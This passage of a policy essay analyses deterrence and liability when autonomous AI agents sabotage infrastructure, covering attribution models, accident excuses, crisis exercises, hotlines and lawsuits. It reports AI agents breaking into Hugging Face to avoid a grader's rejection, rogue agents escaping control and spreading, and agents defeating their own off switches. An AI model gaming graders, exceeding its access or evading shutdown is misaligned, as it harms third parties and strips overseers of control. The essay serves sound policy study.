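gain > (chance of retaliation if it attacks) − (chance of retaliation if nobody attacks).

The subtraction expresses the condition about restraint mathematically, because retaliation that would have come anyway does not deter anyone. The defender retaliates against a suspect when the benefit is greater than the chance that the suspect is innocent, with the extra loss from hitting an innocent state also set at 1. If the benefit is 0.25, the defender must be more than 75 percent sure that the suspect is guilty.

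Suppose Russia becomes more aggressive. After every attack the defender suspects Russia more and everyone else less, so China, Iran and North Korea face less retaliation and attack more often too. This escalation is limited because suspicion depends on how aggressive each state is compared with the others. If they all attacked twice as often, each would still look at least as guilty as before. Wolitzky told MIT News that "imperfect attribution makes deterrence multilateral". If a defender watches only the most likely culprits, it encourages other states to attack.

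Some states create this cover on purpose. American authorities say Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. In the model, attackers prefer to imitate states that are already aggressive or whose attacks are easy to recognise, because clues pointing to such states look convincing.

The model contains no accidents, since every attacker in it chooses to attack. But an agent that enters a foreign grid by accident affects suspicion in much the same way as an aggressive state. If one country's agents often do this, investigators will suspect that country first after each blackout, and other states will find sabotage safer. A country with careless laboratories may therefore weaken deterrence between other states.

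### When better information weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues found that several improvements in attribution strengthen deterrence, but not all of them, as governments usually assume. Fewer false alarms always help, because the defender can then take each remaining clue more seriously. Detecting attacks that used to go unnoticed helps if the new clues identify the culprit correctly, or if the defender remains as good as before at telling attackers apart. But a defender can be better off missing an attack than noticing it and being unable to say who was responsible. If it would not have retaliated against the real culprit anyway, noticing the attack only makes the clues that point to others less reliable.

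The same confusion can make better detection harmful. In one of the paper's examples, Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. It is 76 percent sure when the evidence points to Israel, and certain when the evidence points to Saudi Arabia. Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran is no longer sure enough that an apparently Saudi attack is Saudi, so it stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which begins to attack at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence when the evidence points to Israel falls to 62 percent. It stops retaliating against Israel too, and both countries then attack whenever they can.

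Defenders of power grids could repeat Iran's mistake. Tools that detect an AI agent in a network help defenders remove it, but if the tools show only that some agent was there, they add to the number of known incidents that nobody can attribute.

Better evidence about who attacked can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the United States retaliates two times out of three when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, knowing that this could be a false alarm. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Koreans use, and finds it in a quarter of their attacks. It always retaliates when it finds the snippet. When it doesn't, it has more reason to suspect a false alarm and retaliates only one time in three. A North Korean attack now brings retaliation half the time instead of two-thirds, and in the paper's example the probability that North Korea attacks rises from a quarter to a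 third.

Identifiers for AI agents could weaken deterrence. If every known military agent of one country carried a recognisable mark, ministers might hesitate to act against that country when the mark was absent, and its officers could leave the agents they used for sabotage unmarked. Identifiers are still worth having because they help clear up accidents, but ministers should not treat a missing mark as evidence of innocence.

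The model also supports deciding on a policy in advance. If a defender can commit to retaliating more often than it will later want to, every attacker becomes more cautious. After some ambiguous clues, though, it may do better to retaliate less than it otherwise would. It should also direct its threats at the states most likely to change their behaviour, which are not always the most aggressive. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article for general readers by Baliga and colleagues, recommends acting firmly when the information is good and accepting that no country can deter every cyberattack.

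In the model, adding a more destructive means of retaliation always strengthens deterrence, while adding a milder one can weaken it, because a defender unsure who attacked is tempted to use the milder one. This result is risky as advice because the law allows only non-forcible responses to most sabotage. The states in the model also never hit back after retaliation, so it cannot show how a war might start. The model's results about evidence are safer to rely on.

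### What excuses do to a threat

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker gains 20 from an attack and loses 100 if punished. The threat of punishment deters the attacker if the chance of being identified is above 0.2, because the expected loss is then greater than the gain. A heavy enough punishment can therefore deter attacks even when investigators are mediocre.

Suppose that every identified attacker claims its agent malfunctioned, and that victims accept half of these claims. The expected punishment falls by half, so the chance of identification must be above 0.4 to deter an attack. If victims accept 80 percent of the claims, an identified attacker loses 20 on average, which equals its gain, so even certain identification fails to deter it.

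Wrongful blame has a similar effect. If a state faces a 0.1 chance of punishment even when it holds back, attacking raises its risk of punishment only by the amount above 0.1. To deter it, the chance of identification must then be above 0.3, even if no excuses are accepted.

A careless deployer is harder to influence than an attacker. It does not want a blackout, but it might launch an agent that causes one. Suppose safeguards would cost it 2 and cut the risk of an accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. If the punishment is 100 and identification is certain, safeguards reduce the expected punishment by 4. The reduction shrinks in proportion to the chance of identification, so safeguards are worth buying only if that chance is above 0.5, even if victims excuse nobody. If victims excuse half of all accidents, the reduction is at most 2, so a deployer that considers only its own costs has no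 reason to buy them.

The attacker in this example stands to gain 20 and lose 100, while the deployer compares a small certain expense with a small chance of trouble. A degree of leniency that still deters deliberate attackers may therefore remove any reason for the deployer to take care.

### Disguised attacks and wars over malfunctions

States have usually denied sabotage by saying that someone else did it. With an agent, a state can also admit that the software was its own but deny that anyone told it to do damage. This is useful once investigators have found the operator and the usual denial no longer works. It is also becoming more believable, because each real accident makes a false claim of one harder to reject. Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to become a lasting feature of the world, borrowing the idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents will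 happen in complex, tightly connected systems whatever safety devices they have. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI said that it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

An attacker can prepare a claim of accident in advance by giving its agent a vague goal and wide access, keeping few records, and waiting for it to reach a target such as a power station. Communicating with an agent also leaves traces, so a state that wants to avoid identification already has a reason to give the agent more independence. That independence makes a later claim of accident more plausible, but it also makes a real accident more likely.

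Disguising sabotage as an accident makes it harder to use for coercion. If the attacker wants to force another government to change a policy, that government has to understand who caused the blackout and why. If it believes the cause was a malfunction, it will not change anything. Nye notes that states sometimes leave clues deliberately while keeping up a pretence of deniability, but investigators can read those clues too. The accident excuse is therefore most useful to a state that wants the damage itself, as whoever sent Stuxnet did.

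Victims could stop attackers from using accidents as an excuse by treating every accident as an attack, but they would risk a war over a software fault. In 2022, a maintenance error sent an Indian missile into Pakistan. Under a fixed rule of retaliation, the two nuclear powers would have exchanged fire. Just Security warns that a cyber operation by AI agents could spread too far, or look like an attack on nuclear command systems, and cause a crisis before anyone had explained what was happening.

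Harsh punishment also discourages confession. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in a day after discovering it, but a military unit that expected to be treated as an attacker would be tempted to wipe its logs and say nothing, making it harder to identify. A victim that excuses no accidents therefore hears about fewer real ones and may fight over those it finds, although excusing them too readily invites attacks disguised as accidents.

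One rule between these extremes is for victims to excuse only operators that prove they took proper safeguards, which fits Deeks's view that the deploying state should bear the burden of proof. In the invented numbers, a careless deployer then faces the whole 5 percent risk of punishment and a careful one faces none, so taking safeguards is the better choice if the chance of identification is above 0.4. But a deliberate attacker can also spend 2 on safeguards and be excused.

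Compensation closes part of that gap. If anyone whose agent does damage must pay 30, whatever the excuse, the disguised attacker gains 18 after paying for its safeguards and loses 30 if it is identified. The threat therefore deters it when the chance of identification is above 0.6. The law allows for such a rule, because even a successful plea of force majeure does not settle whether compensation is due. In the table, punishment for an operator without an excuse still totals 100.

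| How victims treat a claimed accident | Chance of identification needed to deter a disguised attack | Chance needed to make safeguards pay |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse none | Above 0.2 | Above 0.5 |
| Excuse half | Above 0.4 | No chance suffices |
| Excuse 80 percent | No chance suffices | No chance suffices |
| Excuse anyone who took safeguards | No chance suffices | Above 0.4 |
| The same, but everyone pays 30 | Above 0.6 | Above about 0.43 |

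The last rule is the only lenient one here that works on both kinds of operator. It needs three times the chance of identification that would deter an attacker if victims excused nobody. It also assumes that a victim can check whether the safeguards existed, which depends on records the operator holds. Still, it has an advantage not included in the numbers, because a government whose agent has strayed knows that it will fare better by admitting this and paying than by being caught in a lie.

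### Whether the threat can move to the decision to deploy

The best reply to the accident problem is that accidents also result from human decisions. Even if nobody intended a blackout, someone decided to launch an agent capable of causing one, how long to test it and who would monitor it. Threats can influence those decisions if states say in advance that they will hold one another responsible for whatever their agents do. On the tool view of attribution, states are already legally responsible for the agents their own forces use, though whether an accident also justifies force is a separate question.

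Threats may realistically influence the decision to deploy an agent, because officials can take their time over it, whereas they may have only minutes to act once something goes wrong. Just Security argues that the United States should require executive-level approval and a documented risk assessment for high-risk offensive operations by AI agents, as it does for covert action. Foreign governments could then direct their threats at a named official who had accepted the risk, and investigators would have a record of the decision. Governments that expect to pay for accidents by private laboratories on their territory also have a reason to supervise those laboratories, although the United States does not accept the duty of due diligence on which such a claim would rest.

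Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, give reasons to doubt that threats will deter states. They argue that states want autonomous cyber weapons to threaten one another's power, fuel and water, and will field them as soon as they can, even before testing is complete. A small power may also want a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates by itself if an enemy destroys the government or cuts it off from its networks. An official who fears that a rival will field such weapons first may worry little about a possible claim for damages.

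A dead hand would also damage deterrence, and the model of Baliga and colleagues helps explain why. It could not wait three months for investigators, so it would retaliate based on early clues, which are often wrong. A state that expected it to retaliate by mistake would have less to gain from holding back.

Deployers may also not believe that their agent will stray. OpenAI's staff let testing continue despite an early warning. If the careless deployer in the calculation thinks its risk is 1 percent, and that safeguards would cut this to 0.2 percent, it expects to save at most 0.8 by spending 2, so even certain identification would not persuade it. Threatening a harsher penalty can raise its expected loss, but only in proportion to its own estimate of the risk.

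Deterrence at the point of deployment will therefore probably work on cautious governments that have trading partners to lose and lawyers who read the accident reports, though these may be the governments that need it least. It will have less effect on a state that feels cornered, and very little on a criminal who downloads a model. Threats against deliberate and serious sabotage are more likely to work, because the gains and risks are clear to whoever gives the order and because victims investigate large attacks hard. But those threats will stop working if victims routinely accept excuses without evidence.

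Threats cannot deter an agent that nobody controls. Dubber and Lazar observe that a runaway drone soon needs fuel and ammunition, while software can copy itself and keep running. Punishing the people who launched such an agent may make others more careful, but it does not stop the agent.

One might try to influence the agent itself, since agents respond to consequences they expect. An agent that expects an attack on a well-defended plant to fail might choose something else, so denial could deter software that has no fear of punishment. The OpenAI agents are not a reassuring precedent, though, because they attacked Hugging Face in response to expecting a grader to reject their answers. Dubber and Lazar rely instead on keeping such weapons from spreading, research into disabling them, and analogue backups that keep essential services running when the computers fail.

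## Preparing before an incident: exercises, warnings and safeguards

Threats will not stop every operator, and they cannot stop an agent that nobody controls, so governments also need to prepare for sabotage they fail to deter. Some officials have already practised making decisions without knowing who attacked them.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In spring 2025 RAND began running an exercise that resembles the invented blackout. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs, each with different players. They acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis.

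In the first phase, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second phase, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, that nobody controlled them, and that they were spreading through computers worldwide and taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew what they were trying to achieve.

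The players' first recommendations depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should act before China could move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue agent was responsible, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. They had to choose, because a government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

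Not knowing who was responsible did not make the participants more cautious. They worried that more attacks were coming, which pushed them towards aggressive responses and disruptive preventive steps. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, and chose to harden critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous machines. In every run they wanted to switch off vulnerable equipment, but they doubted that the government could do so selectively. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

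Once they knew about the agents, all four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. They considered options from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four also called for international cooperation, including with China, and wished that a private channel to Beijing already existed. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the networks needed for that cooperation. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether citizens should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

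The players thought the government lacked a quick way to trace an agent to its owner, a way to tell an accident from an attack, backups for essential services and a written plan. They noted that private companies employ most of the people who understand these models, so the government might have to borrow experts from them.

A president who confronted China in the first week would have threatened an innocent state and then needed its help a week later. This supports holding back accusations at first, but the exercise is weaker evidence than it looks. The designers withheld the culprit's identity and then revealed a rogue agent, so attribution was bound to seem central. They chose that ending because losing control of AI could do enormous harm, and did not claim that it was likely. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and nine of the twelve players in one run were junior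 analysts. RAND drew its findings from notes of the discussions and did not count votes, so we don't know how many players favoured confronting China. Smith and colleagues also mention no discussion of whether 26 deaths amounted to an armed attack, a question that lawyers would raise in a real committee.

### Exercises in Europe

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three similar exercises that RAND Europe ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the ministers' government had funded its developer. In the second phase, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download.

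The European players knew that criminals were responsible, so they spent less effort on attribution and more on their own side's failings. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company, and ministers had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous the model was. The players also lost time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis. When the downloadable model appeared, they lost their leverage over FlowGPT.

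The American players were in the position of the injured state, while the European players were closer to the government of a country whose laboratory has let an agent escape. An injured state that asks such a government to shut down a national champion's test should expect hesitation, even if the government is friendly. The European officials wanted to agree in advance on what counts as a crisis and to have experts who could evaluate models independently.

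Ministers also have to consider their voters. In a survey experiment, the political scientists Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin (2023) varied the kind of attack, the damage, and how soon and with how much certainty the government could name the attacker. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack, and certainty and timing affected it most. A government that is open about its doubts may therefore face less pressure to retaliate.

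### Promising to answer for an agent

Before an incident, a government could publicly promise to take responsibility for every agent it deploys, including one that exceeds its orders. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a 2026 report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggests that states settle such questions of accountability in advance. In particular, it suggests they consider holding a state strictly liable if it loses control of an agent in a high-risk operation and the agent damages critical infrastructure.

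Space law already has a rule of this kind. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if no one proves fault. The rule also covers private launches from the state's territory. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid three million in 1981.

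A state should promise to stop any agent of its own that damages infrastructure and to pay for the damage, without conceding that an accident is an armed attack. Agents are much harder to trace to their owners than satellites are, so a state that plans sabotage can make this promise and then deny that the agent was its own. The promise therefore mainly binds governments that would have admitted the agent was theirs anyway. Their lawyers may also object that it gives up the plea of force majeure, but other governments would have little reason to believe a promise that gave nothing up.

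### Warnings and hotlines

A government hit by a stray AI agent can remove it faster if the agent's operator says where to look. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Ee and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI agents, with shared procedures for reporting strange behaviour and joint plans for disabling escaped agents. They also propose a clearing house, possibly at CCDCOE in Tallinn, to compare reports from many countries and companies.

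Some warning channels already exist. More than a hundred states have joined a UN directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber incidents, which opened in 2024. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended their Cold War hotline to serious cyber incidents, but in 2024 the Kremlin said the line was not in use. A few laws also require private developers to report incidents. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, large developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The 15-day deadline is too long to help a foreign grid operator during a blackout.

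Governments will hesitate to reveal that they had an agent near a foreign network. An attacker could also misuse the hotline by ordering the sabotage and then calling to report an accident. The timing of the call helps to distinguish a real accident from sabotage reported as one. An honest operator has more reason to send a warning before the damage occurs, with enough detail to find the agent, because such a warning would defeat an attacker's own operation.

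### How a stray agent could cause a nuclear crisis

A warning is most urgent when an agent gets into systems connected to nuclear weapons. Ee and colleagues do not expect most cyberattacks to lead to nuclear war. States have nearly always contained their cyber conflicts, and after an attack on banks or hospitals, governments would have time to talk. A state that deliberately wrecked ports or power grids would probably already be prepared for a conventional war.

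They worry more about military networks that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An agent might enter such a network to disrupt conventional operations, or stray into it from a civilian grid. The country that runs the network would then find an intruder in a system that also carries nuclear warnings or orders, and might conclude, even if nothing had been damaged, that someone was preparing a first strike to destroy its missiles. A Russian intercontinental missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, so leaders who fear losing their own weapons have little time to find out what the intruder was doing.

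Agents raise this risk by making operations cheaper, so states will run more of them and will sooner or later hit the wrong network. Owners are also less able to predict how their agents will fail. A criminal's agent could cause the same alarm, and during a crisis the victim might blame a rival state. For now, senior American commanders regard the cyber threat to their nuclear command systems as fairly minimal, partly because much of the equipment is old and has few connections, but modernisation will add more. Ee and colleagues themselves call the danger highly uncertain.

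They want states to pledge not to send agents into nuclear command systems. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that covers launches, not intrusions. A pledge on intrusions could be hard to keep, because an operator may not know which of a rival's ordinary networks carry nuclear traffic. The rival will not publish a list of those networks, because it would show attackers what to target.

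### Tests and off switches

Testing before deployment is meant to catch deviating agents before they can do harm. Ee and colleagues propose that states test offensive agents in isolated copies of real networks and explain, with evidence, why each is safe enough to use. People would watch any agent meant to destroy equipment and be able to stop it immediately. Other agents often work without contact with their operators, so each would carry a separate monitoring program that could shut it down. The proposal goes further than Deeks's "abundance of caution" because its safeguards continue after launch.

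The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires realistic testing and, for some systems, approval by senior officials, but it does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities. Private laboratories have begun to tighten their own tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

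The main difficulty, as Ee and colleagues admit, is that an agent built to defeat security measures may also defeat its own safeguards. Many of the safeguards they describe are also untested. An enemy who discovers an off switch can use it to disable the agent, so a military operator will want to keep the switch secret or leave it out. Other states therefore cannot check that it exists.

Governments can already make a company switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Csernatoni and Pawlak recount that in June 2026 an American export-control directive in effect made Anthropic disable two of its most advanced models for every customer. The company restored them on 1 July. The directive would not have reached downloaded copies, which is the problem the European officials faced in the second phase of their exercise.

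### Keeping agents away from power and water

Under one of the voluntary norms that UN experts set out in 2015, a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that breaches its international obligations and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs the infrastructure's service to the public. A state whose AI agent accidentally caused a blackout could cite the word "intentionally" to argue that it had respected the norm.

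Ee and colleagues propose that states commit not to deploy agents against critical infrastructure or civilian targets. They think a complete ban on autonomous cyber agents is unlikely to succeed, since states have failed for years to agree on a ban on autonomous weapons. Their narrower commitment would handle accidents better than the 2015 wording if it covered any entry into these networks, not just attacks. A state would then break the commitment by sending an agent in, and nobody would have to prove what it intended the agent to do there.

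That broader version would also rule out spying, which many governments will not give up. American agencies reported in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a group they link to the Chinese state, had kept access to some infrastructure operators' networks for at least five years. They believed the group wanted to be ready to disrupt the networks in a crisis. China denied involvement. The UN's 2015 norms have not prevented this kind of preparation, and a new pledge would be just as hard to verify. The permanent UN forum can add to those norms only by consensus, so a pledge among a smaller group, perhaps starting with Washington and Beijing, is more realistic. Ee and colleagues also think direct talks between states may be more fruitful than the UN.

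### Limiting the harm

A government can protect its own utilities without anyone else's agreement, and the same protection works against both saboteurs and stray agents. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release generally. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, but it struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better, but ordinary security and alert staff clearly made a difference in this test.

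Small utilities seldom have either. Ee and colleagues expect AI to favour attackers at first, because attackers can tolerate unreliable tools and small organisations adopt new defences slowly. They recommend subsidies, shared security services and technical help for these organisations. They also recommend simple defensive tools over powerful autonomous ones, which could do great damage if an inexperienced utility set them up badly.

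Manual back-up is needed in case an agent gets past the other safeguards. Ukrainian crews restored power largely by hand in 2015, and the players in RAND's exercise wanted fallback systems for finance, food and health care as well. Utilities would have to keep old switches and valves in working order and train people to use them, though they may never be needed. A private utility that pays for this gets little credit from customers, so governments will probably have to require it or share the cost. Some modern plants may also be too complex to run by hand for long.

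### Lawsuits against developers

Lawsuits are the main pressure on private developers. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. He sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules against public nuisances, which are interferences with rights that a community shares. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta says OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

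Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous and ignored signs that agents had escaped. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that the company allegedly answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. The court has yet to rule on these allegations.

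Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of money and profits, and a $2,500 penalty per violation from each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but an order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more.

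California is suing on behalf of its own public, so a foreign waterworks would have to bring its own case. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says American courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. The waterworks would then have to prove negligence, which is difficult while the industry is still working out what reasonable care means. A lawsuit would at least help with evidence, because American courts can order a company to hand over documents, in some cases for use in a foreign trial.

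Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). The law resembles the tool view of attribution in international law. But it only removes a defence, so the victim still has to prove the rest of its case. Srinivasan also notes that the EU's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers, and leaves gaps when an agent acts in ways that nobody considered when designing it.

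Lawyers disagree about how much the law needs to change. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can address much of the problem. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, disagrees and proposes three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds the gaps in the law especially serious for model developers. A contributor to Lawfare would place more responsibility on users who can understand an agent's risks, so that developers still release useful but imperfect tools. That might suit a bank deploying an agent in its own offices, but a waterworks attacked by a stranger's agent never chose to take the risk.

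Another objection to liability, which Ramakrishnan makes in the Yale Journal on Regulation, is that developers who fear lawsuits will investigate and disclose fewer of the new risks they create, although society depends on them to find those risks. The California case shows how this could happen. Bonta is using OpenAI's own admissions against it, and another company might keep fewer records as a result. Ramakrishnan would add regulation before harm occurs, with officials or independent experts checking that developers properly investigate and reduce the risks. If regulators also received incident reports, an injured state could call officials who already knew which laboratories had lost control of an agent.
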